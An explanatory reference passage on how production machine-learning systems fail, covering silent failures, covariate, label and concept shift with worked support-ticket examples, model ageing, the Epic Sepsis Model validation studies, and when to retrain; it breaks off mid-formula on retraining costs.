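# How Production Machine-Learning Systems Fail: Data Mismatch, Metric Gaps and Technical Debt

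## How production machine-learning systems work and the three ways they fail

A production machine-learning system is a machine-learning model in real use, together with the data pipelines, code, settings and monitoring around it. The model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. Banks use such systems to catch fraudulent payments, grocers to forecast next week's stock, and software companies to sort customer messages. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, counts a system as in production when it works on live or operational data and its outputs affect users, other software or an organisation's decisions.

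The model is usually a small part of a production machine-learning system. In the 2015 Google paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues suggested that learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system, and that the rest could be "glue" code that moves data in and out of ready-made packages. Any of this other code can fail, and a customer who sees a bad prediction can't tell which part of the system caused it.

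Suppose a software company receives more support tickets (records of individual customers' problems) than its senior engineers could read. A model scores each ticket, and the system escalates those with high scores, sending them straight to a senior engineer instead of the ordinary support desk. *Customer Support Ticket Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering* (Montgomery, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a real version of this task, studied with IBM on 2.5 million tickets and 10,000 escalations. That model only warned the support staff, who made the decisions themselves. Some newer systems use a large language model, such as the agent described in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which questions the customer before routing the case.

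### A training run

The company starts with its old tickets. A production system collects them on a schedule, whereas a researcher might gather them once, by hand. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers. Several described scheduled chains of tasks that pull in new records, clean them and compute features, which are the input values a model uses to make a prediction. Retraining was often another task in the chain. For support tickets, the features might include how many days the ticket has been open, how long the customer waited for a first reply, how often the customer has raised the ticket's severity, and how many earlier tickets the customer escalated. The IBM model used all of these, and Montgomery and colleagues identified them largely by asking support analysts what made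 customers escalate.

A ticket's feature values change over time, so someone has to choose when to record them. For the IBM data, the researchers used the values just before the ticket escalated, or just before it closed if it never escalated. This keeps the effects of an escalation out of the inputs. It also means that every training example is a ticket about to escalate or close, while a live ticket might be only two days old, with its outcome still undecided. The training data and live data therefore differ even without a bug.

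Each old ticket also needs a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The obvious label is whether the customer demanded an escalation. Labels come late because a new ticket has none until it escalates or closes. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on live predictions always took at least two weeks, when it came at all.

Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The team next evaluates the model offline by scoring it on stored data, normally tickets kept back from training. Accuracy would have been a misleading score for the IBM data, which had one escalated ticket for every 250 others, because a model that never predicted an escalation would be right 99.6% of the time. The researchers instead measured recall, the share of real escalations that the model caught, and precision, the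 share of its warnings that were right. Their first version had a recall of 80% and a precision of 1.65%, or about one correct warning in sixty. IBM's analysts accepted this because they considered missing a customer worse than raising a false alarm.

A model with a good offline score is then released in stages. The interviewed engineers usually used one to four stages, such as a test environment followed by growing shares of customers, and a person checked the numbers before each promotion. Online evaluation during these stages measures the model's effect on live users, and many teams wanted to see a product measure improve, such as the share of people who subscribe, before they went further. This caution is reasonable because models can perform worse on real traffic than in tests. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) studied a deployed office assistant that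 routes each request to one of 110 specialised agents. Routing scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on real traffic than in their main tests. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports an accuracy gain of up to 30.6% over the older system, but the tests used synthetic scenarios, so the gain may not be the same with real customers.

### A live request

A customer files a ticket saying that invoices have stopped printing. The serving side of the system, which runs the trained model on live requests, looks up the customer's history, computes the features and passes them to the model. The model returns a number between 0 and 1, and if it is above a threshold, the ticket goes to a senior engineer.

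Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, draw a generic pipeline in which training and serving share the steps that clean the data and compute the features. Where a company writes those steps separately for training and serving, the two versions can start to produce different results. Systems often also apply hand-written rules after the model runs. One of the engineers in the 2024 interviews worked on a system that allocates resources among customers, and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic its fixed rules reserved some for hospitals. Another worked on a support chatbot and filtered out any suggested reply that mentioned a time of day, because the model did not have the business's opening hours. The output that reaches the customer therefore depends on the model, lookups and rules together, and it may differ from what the team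 tested.

As with any web service, engineers monitor whether the system is up, how fast it responds and how many requests fail. They also monitor the data, for instance whether values stay within bounds or what fraction of a feature is blank. One engineer gave the example of data that should cover 50 states but covers only 40. A practitioner in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how teams turn prototypes into working systems, had engineers alerted whenever a live feed had missing data. The system can measure accuracy only after the labels arrive and it matches them to the earlier predictions by ticket number.

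Newly labelled tickets are used in the next training run. Retraining intervals in the interviews ranged from an hour to a few months, and none of the 18 engineers reported a scientific way of choosing one; one called it "finger to the wind". By the time of retraining, the model's earlier outputs have already changed the data, which engineers call a feedback loop. For example, a customer whose ticket went promptly to a senior engineer has less reason to complain.

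### Silent failure

Ordinary software often fails in ways that people notice, such as a page that doesn't load or a program that stops with an error. A machine-learning system can fail that way too, but it can also have a silent failure, in which it keeps answering every request on time and in the right format while the answers get worse and no alarm goes off.

Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, explains this by separating two kinds of expectation. A translation service should return a French sentence within a second, and the sentence should be a correct translation. Users know at once if nothing comes back, but they may never find out that a translation is wrong, since they presumably asked for it because they don't know French. Similarly, if the ticket system gives a customer in real trouble a score of 0.12, the error may go unnoticed because 0.12 is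 a valid score.

A deeper reason is that nobody can write down what the right output would be. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, which a tester can check against the tax code, with a function that transcribes speech, for which no specification defines when the result is correct or good enough. Teams therefore judge a model by its average performance and accept some wrong answers as normal. That is reasonable, but it means a tester can no longer treat one wrong escalation as proof of a fault, and a slow rise in wrong escalations is hard to distinguish from the errors the team had already accepted. Because labels take two weeks to arrive, the rise can continue for some time before anyone can measure it.

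Standard monitoring can miss these failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, defines silent failures as those that return the web's ordinary success code and pass every standard health check. Data checks help, but Shankar and Parameswaran point out that performance can fall without breaking any of the rules that engineers thought to write. The rules also produce many false alarms, and one interviewed engineer said that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Some faults produce no sign that a rule could detect. Another engineer described a code change that swapped two variables in the training procedure. Training accuracy stayed high, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to read the code closely.

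Production failures also affect large AI companies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of responses from its language model Claude between August and early September 2025. One of the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers. Users complained that the answers were getting worse, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the company admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems.

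Nobody really knows how common silent failures are. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. One independent researcher assembled that sample, and failures enter the public record only if they eventually surface, so the figure is better evidence that many silent failures happen than of their true share.

### The three kinds of failure

When the ticket system does badly, the cause might be any of three rather different things, and they call for different repairs.

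The data may have changed. Say the company trained its model on two years of tickets about desktop software and has since launched a phone app. App customers write shorter tickets, reply faster and raise the severity sooner. The training data contains few tickets like these, so the model predicts app customers' escalations poorly. This is a distribution mismatch, meaning any difference in statistical pattern between the training data and the data the model receives in serving. There are several types of mismatch, which need different remedies.

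A model may also predict the wrong thing well. The label records whether a customer demanded an escalation, but the company wants to reach customers in serious trouble before the damage is done. A customer with a misaligned logo may demand a manager while a small clinic that has lost access to its records waits politely. A model that ranks the logo request above the clinic's can be correct according to the label. Escalation demands are a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. The metric gap is the difference between how well a system does on the proxy and how well it serves the goal.

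The third possibility is a fault in the engineering. Two years ago someone wrote a quick script to turn the severity options on the ticket form into the numbers that the model takes as input. The script has no tests, its writer has left, and two other programs now rely on its output. Then the web team rewords the option "Critical". The script doesn't recognise the new wording and fills in the lowest severity. Both that number and the model's resulting score look plausible, but urgent tickets go to the bottom of the pile. Shortcuts like this script make later changes harder, faults more common and repairs slower, and the usual name for this burden is technical debt.

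These ideas come from separate literatures. Statisticians study how predictors behave when their data change. For example, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a fall in performance into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcomes. Measurement theory has long studied the gap between a number and the thing it stands for, and practitioners encounter it too. In an example from *Slow Growth and Optimization and Complex models*, a reposted part of Google's advice to machine-learning engineers, a new feature improves an app store's predictions and raises the install rate, but daily active users fall by 5% and the team decides not to launch. Technical debt comes from software engineering, where Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. No recognised founding text puts the three together, and other classifications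 divide the field differently.

### An accounting identity

Real failures mix the three, so some bookkeeping helps. The identity below is this reference's own device and not a result from the literature.

Let $M$ be the measured score and $U$ the success at the real goal, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be the training data and $Q$ the serving data. Let $f$ be the model as designed and $g$ the system that actually runs, with all its scripts, lookups and rules. Then

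$$M_P(f) - U_Q(g) = [M_P(f) - M_Q(f)] + [M_Q(f) - U_Q(f)] + [U_Q(f) - U_Q(g)].$$

The left side is the total difference between the score the company saw before release and the good the system does now. The equation always holds because $M_Q(f)$ and $U_Q(f)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The two terms in the first bracket differ only in the data, those in the second only in the measure, and those in the third only in the system.

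For the tickets, let $M$ be the share of customer-demanded escalations that the system flagged beforehand, and $U$ the share of customers in serious trouble whom it got to a senior engineer in time. The number of escalations per day has to stay fixed in both, or a system that escalated everything would score perfectly. With invented figures:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $M_P(f)$ | Measured score on tickets kept back from the training data | 0.90 |
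| $M_Q(f)$ | Measured score of the same model on this month's tickets | 0.84 |
| $U_Q(f)$ | Share of troubled customers whom the model as designed would reach in time | 0.75 |
| $U_Q(g)$ | Share whom the running system does reach in time | 0.70 |

Of the total gap of 0.20, data mismatch accounts for 0.06, the metric gap for 0.09, and the fault in the running system for 0.05. A team that blamed the whole gap on stale data and retrained on fresh tickets, with the same labels and script, would address less than a third of it.

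*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses the same kind of sum on a narrower question, which falls entirely within the first bracket above. It writes a model's loss of performance as a sum of differences whose intermediate terms cancel, and so divides the loss among types of data change. The paper applies this to a model that predicts employment, trained on people in West Virginia, whose accuracy falls from 70% to 61% in Maryland.

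Measuring $U$ takes a lot of work because someone has to review a sample of tickets and judge who was really in trouble. The middle bracket subtracts one kind of quantity from another. Although $M$ and $U$ both run from 0 to 1, a point of $M$ isn't necessarily worth the same as a point of $U$. The bracket can also be negative if the system serves the goal better than its score indicates.

The size of each part also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the company changes the system first, then the data, then the metric. The old tickets came through the old form, on which the script works, so the running system scores 0.90 on them, the same as the designed model, and the fault accounts for none of the drop. If the running system's measured score on this month's tickets is 0.80, the data step accounts for 0.10 and the metric step for another 0.10. The total is still 0.20, but the fault's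 share is now counted under the other two steps.

Banks have the same problem when they explain why one loss forecast differs from the previous one. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, show that when inputs are replaced one at a time, the parts always add up exactly to the total change, but the size of each part can depend on the order. To address this, they use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same averaging to changes in a model's data. With three switches, there are eight combinations to evaluate, including the start and end points. For the tickets, some of the other six can't be evaluated. One of them requires judging today's system by the real goal on the old tickets, but nobody recorded at the time which of those customers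 were in serious trouble.

How we classify a fault is also partly a choice. The script gives the model inputs unlike those it trained on, so one could fairly call this fault a data mismatch. It falls in the last bracket here only because $Q$ describes the tickets as customers sent them, before the company's code processes them.

The last bracket captures only faults that have already appeared, so it cannot measure debt. The day before the web team reworded the form, $g$ behaved just as $f$ did and the bracket was zero, yet the script was just as fragile. Not every fault comes from debt, since a careful team with clean code can still make a typing error. Mismatch and metric gap are differences that one could in principle measure today, whereas debt is a lasting condition of the system that makes faults more likely and repairs slower. If 40 customers a day are in serious trouble, a loss of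 0.05 means the system fails to reach two of them each day. The identity gives the same 0.05 whether the team finds and fixes the script by evening, missing two customers, or takes six weeks, missing 84.

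## When the world differs from the training data

In the ticket example, changed data accounted for 0.06 of the gap between the test score and the good the system does. The company can't work out from that figure how to recover the loss, because the remedy depends on what changed. Only some changes require newly labelled tickets.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $x$ stand for a ticket's features and $y$ for its label, which is 1 if the customer demands an escalation and 0 otherwise. The training data follow a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of features and label. It splits into factors in two ways:

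$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

In the first split, $P(x)$ describes how common each sort of ticket is, and $P(y\mid x)$ how likely a ticket with those features is to escalate. In the second, $P(y)$ is the overall escalation rate, and $P(x\mid y)$ describes what escalating and non-escalating tickets look like. As before, $Q$ is the distribution in serving. Changing one factor and holding the other fixed gives three standard kinds of shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out in this form:

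| Kind | Serving distribution | Ticket example | Data that can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ | More customers write about printing, but a given printing ticket is as likely to escalate as before | Old labelled tickets and new unlabelled ones |
| Label shift | $Q(y)\,P(x\mid y)$ | Escalations double, but escalating tickets look as they always did | The same, plus the model's known error rates |
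| Concept shift | $P(x)\,Q(y\mid x)$ | The same tickets arrive, but customers lose patience sooner | New labelled tickets |

These terms overlap a little. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hospital that trains a pneumonia model in August, when 0.1% of its patients have the disease. In January the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The disease still looks the same on an X-ray, so this is label shift. But a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic, so $P(y\mid x)$ has changed too, and someone who looked only at that factor would call it concept shift.

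The direction of causation gives some guidance about which description fits. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the inputs cause the label. Lipton and colleagues recommend label shift when the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Support tickets have some of both, since a long wait helps cause an escalation, while angry wording is more like a symptom of a customer who already intended to demand one.

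### Covariate shift and importance weights

Suppose the model gets 2% of common tickets wrong and 20% of rare ones. When rare tickets are 10% of traffic, the overall error is

$$0.9\times 2\%+0.1\times 20\%=3.8\%.$$

Then the company signs several hospitals and rare tickets become 40% of traffic. The error rises to

$$0.6\times 2\%+0.4\times 20\%=9.2\%.$$

The model handles each kind of ticket as well as before, but it now receives more of the kind it handles badly.

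The team could have worked out the 9.2% without a single new label. It takes 1,000 old labelled test tickets, of which 900 are common, with 18 errors, and 100 are rare, with 20 errors. It then multiplies each ticket by an importance weight, $Q(x)/P(x)$, which is how much more common that sort of ticket is now than in the old data. The weight is $0.6/0.9=0.67$ for a common ticket and $0.4/0.1=4$ for a rare one. The weighted errors come to $18\times 0.67+20\times 4=92$ per 1,000, or 9.2%. This works for any loss $\ell$, meaning any number that scores a prediction against the label:

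$$\sum_{x,y} Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x,y).$$

The left side is the average loss in serving, and the right side is a weighted average over the old data. Training can use the same weights, so that an error on a rare ticket counts for more. Lipton and colleagues credit that proposal to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

Real tickets have dozens of features and don't fall into two clear groups, so a team has to estimate the ratio. Teams often do this by mixing equal numbers of old and new tickets and training a second model to tell them apart. If that model gives a ticket an 80% chance of being new, the ticket's weight is $0.8/0.2=4$.

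Even when weighting works, it makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted tickets dominate the average. A standard rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this rule, the 1,000 tickets above are equivalent to only about 500 unweighted ones.

Weighting fails if $P(x)$ is zero for some kind of ticket that now arrives, because the ratio is undefined and there is no old ticket to apply it to. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, therefore require that any input found in serving also be possible in the training data. Say 20% of tickets now come from the phone app and none of the old ones did. If the error on the other 80% is 3.8%, the overall error could be anywhere from about 3%, if the model gets every app ticket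 right, to 23%, if it gets every one wrong. The weighted average covers only old tickets, so it leaves out the app tickets. One sign of this is that correct weights would average 0.8 instead of 1.

Thin coverage is nearly as bad. If only one of 1,000 old tickets were an app ticket, it would have a weight of 200, and the estimated error would change by 20 percentage points depending on whether the model got that ticket right.

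### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Under label shift, a team without new labels can use the model's own predictions to estimate how often each label now occurs, even if the model is fairly poor.

Suppose 10% of the old test tickets escalated, and the model flagged 80% of those and 10% of the rest. If escalating tickets still look the same, the model still flags them at the same rates, because its output depends only on the features. With a new escalation rate $\pi$, the share of all tickets it flags is

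$$0.8\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.1+0.7\,\pi.$$

At the old escalation rate of 10%, the model flags 17% of tickets. If it flags 24% of this month's tickets, then $\pi=(0.24-0.1)/0.7=0.20$. The escalation rate has doubled, although the share of tickets flagged has risen by less than half. Similarly, Lipton and colleagues suspected that the true pneumonia rate in their January example was above the 5% that the model predicted.

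For more than two labels, the method needs a confusion matrix $C$, a table whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of all the old examples for which the model predicts label $i$ and the true label is $j$. Let $\mu$ be the vector of each prediction's share in serving, and let $w_j=Q(y=j)/P(y=j)$ be the weight for label $j$. Then $\mu=Cw$, so $w=C^{-1}\mu$. In the ticket example, the weight is 2 for tickets that escalated and 0.89 for the others. The team can use these weights to re-estimate the error or retrain the model.

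Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, provided that $P(x\mid y)$ has stayed fixed, the training data contain every label that now occurs, and $C$ has an inverse. With two labels, the last condition means that the model must flag the two groups at different rates. The closer those rates are, the more sampling error affects the estimate. In the example above, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate of $\pi$ by 1.4 points. If the model flagged 30% of escalating tickets and 20% of the rest, the same error would change it by 10 points.

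Epidemiologists published a version of the confusion-matrix method in 1966, which Lipton and colleagues learned of only after submitting their paper. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares the confusion-matrix method with a maximum-likelihood method. The maximum-likelihood method treats the model's predicted probabilities as the true ones, so it relies on them being roughly accurate.

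### Why unlabelled data can't reveal a concept shift

In a pure concept shift, $Q(x)=P(x)$. The model is a fixed function of $x$, so the distribution of its scores doesn't change either. Any alarm that a team computes from inputs, scores or both will therefore fire no more often than before. Suppose customers who had waited three days used to demand an escalation 10% of the time, and now do so 30% of the time because a competitor has started answering within hours. The system receives the same tickets and gives them the same scores, so the change appears only in the labels, which the company doesn't have yet.

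*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that a detector without labels can pick up a change in the inputs, or a change in both factors together, but not a change in $P(y\mid x)$ alone. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), people use such detectors anyway because they assume the two factors often change at the same time. That assumption may be reasonable, since a new competitor probably affects both who writes in and how patient they are, but a team that relies on it should know it is an assumption.

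Unlabelled data alone can't establish a model's accuracy, even when they show that the inputs have changed. Garg and colleagues proved that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine a model's accuracy only if some further assumption determines $Q(y\mid x)$. Suppose the ticket model in the last example uses one feature, whether the customer has raised the severity, and flags every such ticket. This month it flags 24%. The company would have the same data under label shift as under covariate shift, but the model's error rate would differ. Under label shift, the escalation rate is 20% and the model gets 12% of tickets wrong. Under covariate shift, a flagged ticket is as likely to escalate as it was before, so the escalation rate is 13% and the error rate is 14.5%.

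Garg and colleagues offer a practical way to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the estimate. On image and text benchmarks, the method was two to four times more accurate than earlier ones. According to their theorem, it must still fail on some shifts in the data, and a team can't tell from unlabelled data whether it is facing one of them.

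The remedy for concept shift is therefore to label some recent tickets. A random sample of 400 is usually enough to measure an error rate near 20% to within four percentage points. The same sample can guide training. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) uses labelled validation data from the new distribution to estimate weights for the training examples, so it can handle cases where the inputs stay the same and only their relation to the labels changes.

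### How common each kind is

Much of the research on distribution mismatch concerns covariate shift, perhaps because it is the easiest kind to correct. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether it is also the most common. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses five large tabular datasets, meaning data in rows and columns like the ticket features. Three come from US Census surveys and two from traffic records. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models in one place and tested them in another, using 22 learning methods and more than 86,000 model configurations. They then split each loss of accuracy into the parts due to changed inputs and to changed $P(y\mid x)$, using the method that Cai and colleagues had applied to employment in West Virginia and Maryland.

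Among 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than eight points, 87.2% owed over half of the fall to a changed $P(y\mid x)$. (The paper's introduction puts the share at 80%.) The researchers also picked out seven comparisons:

| Prediction | Training data | Test data | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed $P(y\mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
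| Income of $50,000 or more | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

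WhyShift deliberately constructs its last comparison to have a covariate shift. Among the real cases, changed inputs caused most of the performance drop only in New York between 2010 and 2017. This is also the only comparison between two times instead of two places, which matters because most production systems stay in one place while time passes. WhyShift is therefore good evidence that moving a model to a new place tends to break the relation between inputs and answers, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a model that stays in one place. It also divides shifts only into changes in the inputs and changes in that relation, with no separate category for label shift, which can change both.

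Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause many of these concept shifts. For incomes in Puerto Rico, they guessed that the missing feature was how well a person speaks English, which matters differently where most people speak Spanish. When they added it from the census, the fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The relation between inputs and income had seemed to change partly because the model lacked one of the inputs. However, the same feature brought no significant improvement when they tested the California model in South Dakota, so a team would have to find the missing feature for each new place.

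In the WhyShift experiments with a small labelling budget, adding labelled records for 250 Puerto Ricans from the groups where $P(y\mid x)$ differed most helped more than adding records for 250 chosen at random. Methods designed to withstand distribution shift did less well. Their rankings changed between comparisons, and no family of methods was reliably best. WhyShift covers only economic and transport data, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* provides 15 more tasks, in fields including healthcare and education.

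Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in text and images, because the words or pixels usually contain most of what is needed to find the answer. If so, the main risk for a language model would be that its test prompts differ from its real traffic. For example, testers tend to write complete requests, while a customer might type only "still broken". The office assistant that Gillespie and Perry studied routed real requests less accurately than test ones, which is consistent with such a difference, but the lower score alone isn't enough to tell which factor changed.

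A team can apply importance weights to prompts by sorting them into types, measuring the error on each type, and weighting those errors by the current mix of types. Few prompts are identical, so this assumes that the model does equally well on old and new prompts of the same type. If no tester wrote anything like "still broken", the data doesn't cover such prompts and the weights can't help. Concept shift can also affect text. For example, the right answer to "How do I export my invoices?" changes when the web team moves the button.

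### How models age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) measured how models' errors change as time passes after training. The study paired each of 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, air travel and finance with four standard kinds of model, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from some time later. The researchers divided the model's squared error at that later time by its squared error when new, so a ratio of 2 means that the squared error had doubled.

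The study found that performance degraded in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. This figure does not measure how much accuracy a typical model loses. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In some, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after about a year while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

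Vela and colleagues chose datasets with several years of complete records and no abrupt changes in the quantity to predict, and kept only model-dataset pairs in which the model was fairly accurate at first. The datasets were therefore not a random sample of industry, but the result is in one way more worrying because nothing obvious had happened to the data.

The researchers conclude that ageing is separate from data drift, which can trigger it but can't fully explain it. It is hard to see how that could be literally true.

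A fixed model's average error depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and answers, so if that distribution stays the same, the average error does too. The more likely explanation is that the data drifted in ways that a plot of daily averages doesn't show, and that some models were more sensitive to this than others. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so it can't predict a share price higher than any it trained on. If the price rises slowly and steadily, it will eventually exceed the highest price the model can predict. Despite this objection, Vela and colleagues' practical advice to test how a model ages before choosing it, and to measure its error in service as often as possible, still holds.

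### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

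Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

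Jercich reports Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first, and had chosen a low threshold that suits a team wanting to flag more patients. It added that the model would probably have caught those 183 patients, whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

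The choice of threshold can't explain the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of patients with sepsis that this one missed. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hospital's own committee had chosen this threshold for alerts, within the range that Epic recommended. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but they amount to about one in 38 patients with an alert.

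A distribution mismatch could explain the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63, since Epic developed the model on data from three other organisations, but there are at least two rival explanations. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, gave one in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. On this account, much of the fall came from a change in the measure.

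A model's measured accuracy also depends on which predictions are counted. Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's original sepsis model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. Its AUC was 0.87 when they included every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they stopped at the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they stopped at the first sign that clinicians were already testing for or treating it. The model's inputs include clinicians' orders, so a high risk score may partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. An earlier cutoff also leaves less data on each patient, which could account for some of the fall. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in other workflows had published reports of good effects on patients.

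Patient mix probably matters as well. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A pure label shift can't explain this result. If sepsis becomes more common but patients with and without it each look the same as before, the scores within each group don't change, and neither does the AUC. Patients with and without sepsis must have been harder to tell apart at the hospitals where the model did worse. Separating this effect from the other two would require evaluating the model at Michigan and at Epic's original three organisations with the same definition and cutoff.

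Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. False alarms were still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

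All four systems had trained the new version locally, so the study doesn't show how much local training contributed. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local training at three Boston-area hospitals and still got an AUC of 0.86. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the new model itself, although the two studies selected predictions differently, which can greatly affect the AUC. When Tuttle and colleagues judged predictions hour by hour instead of taking each patient's highest score, the AUC fell to 0.62.

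The definition of sepsis also matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters and got an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions they used. They detected no decline over the roughly six-month study period. The original model is a weaker example of data mismatch than it first appears, because changing the definition or the cutoff can change its score as much as using it at a different hospital.

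### Whether to retrain

When a model has got worse, retraining on recent data is clearly right if the company has new kinds of tickets that the old data don't cover, or if a concept shift has made the old labels misleading. Under covariate shift with good coverage, though, the old tickets still show the correct relation between features and escalation. Discarding them loses information, and reweighting them may be enough.

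Even after a concept shift, a small sample of new data can give a worse estimate than a large sample of old data. Suppose the company wants the escalation rate for one unusual kind of ticket. Of its 400 old examples, 20% escalated, but the true rate has since risen to 30%. An estimate from the old data will be off by about 10 points. An estimate from 25 new tickets will typically be off by about 9 points through chance alone, which is hardly better. If the true rate had risen only to 25%, the old data would give the better estimate, with an error of about 5 points against nearly 9. With 100 new tickets and a true rate of 30%, the new data would be clearly better.

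Recent data can also leave out part of a cycle. Vela and colleagues trained the same neural network on either a full year or three months of the same weather data. With three months, the model's errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher. But a longer history includes more outdated records, and the researchers found no general rule for balancing "recent enough" against "large enough". A temporary change causes similar trouble. If a team retrains on tickets from a week-long outage, the new model may suit those tickets just as the outage ends.

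Then there is the cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the problem as a series of yes-or-no decisions. Let $c$ be the cost of retraining, $e$ the cost of one unit of loss, and $N$ the number of predictions in each period. Dividing the total cost by $eN$ gives the quantity to minimise:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(L_t+\alpha\,\theta_t\right),\qquad \alpha=\frac{c}{eN}.$$

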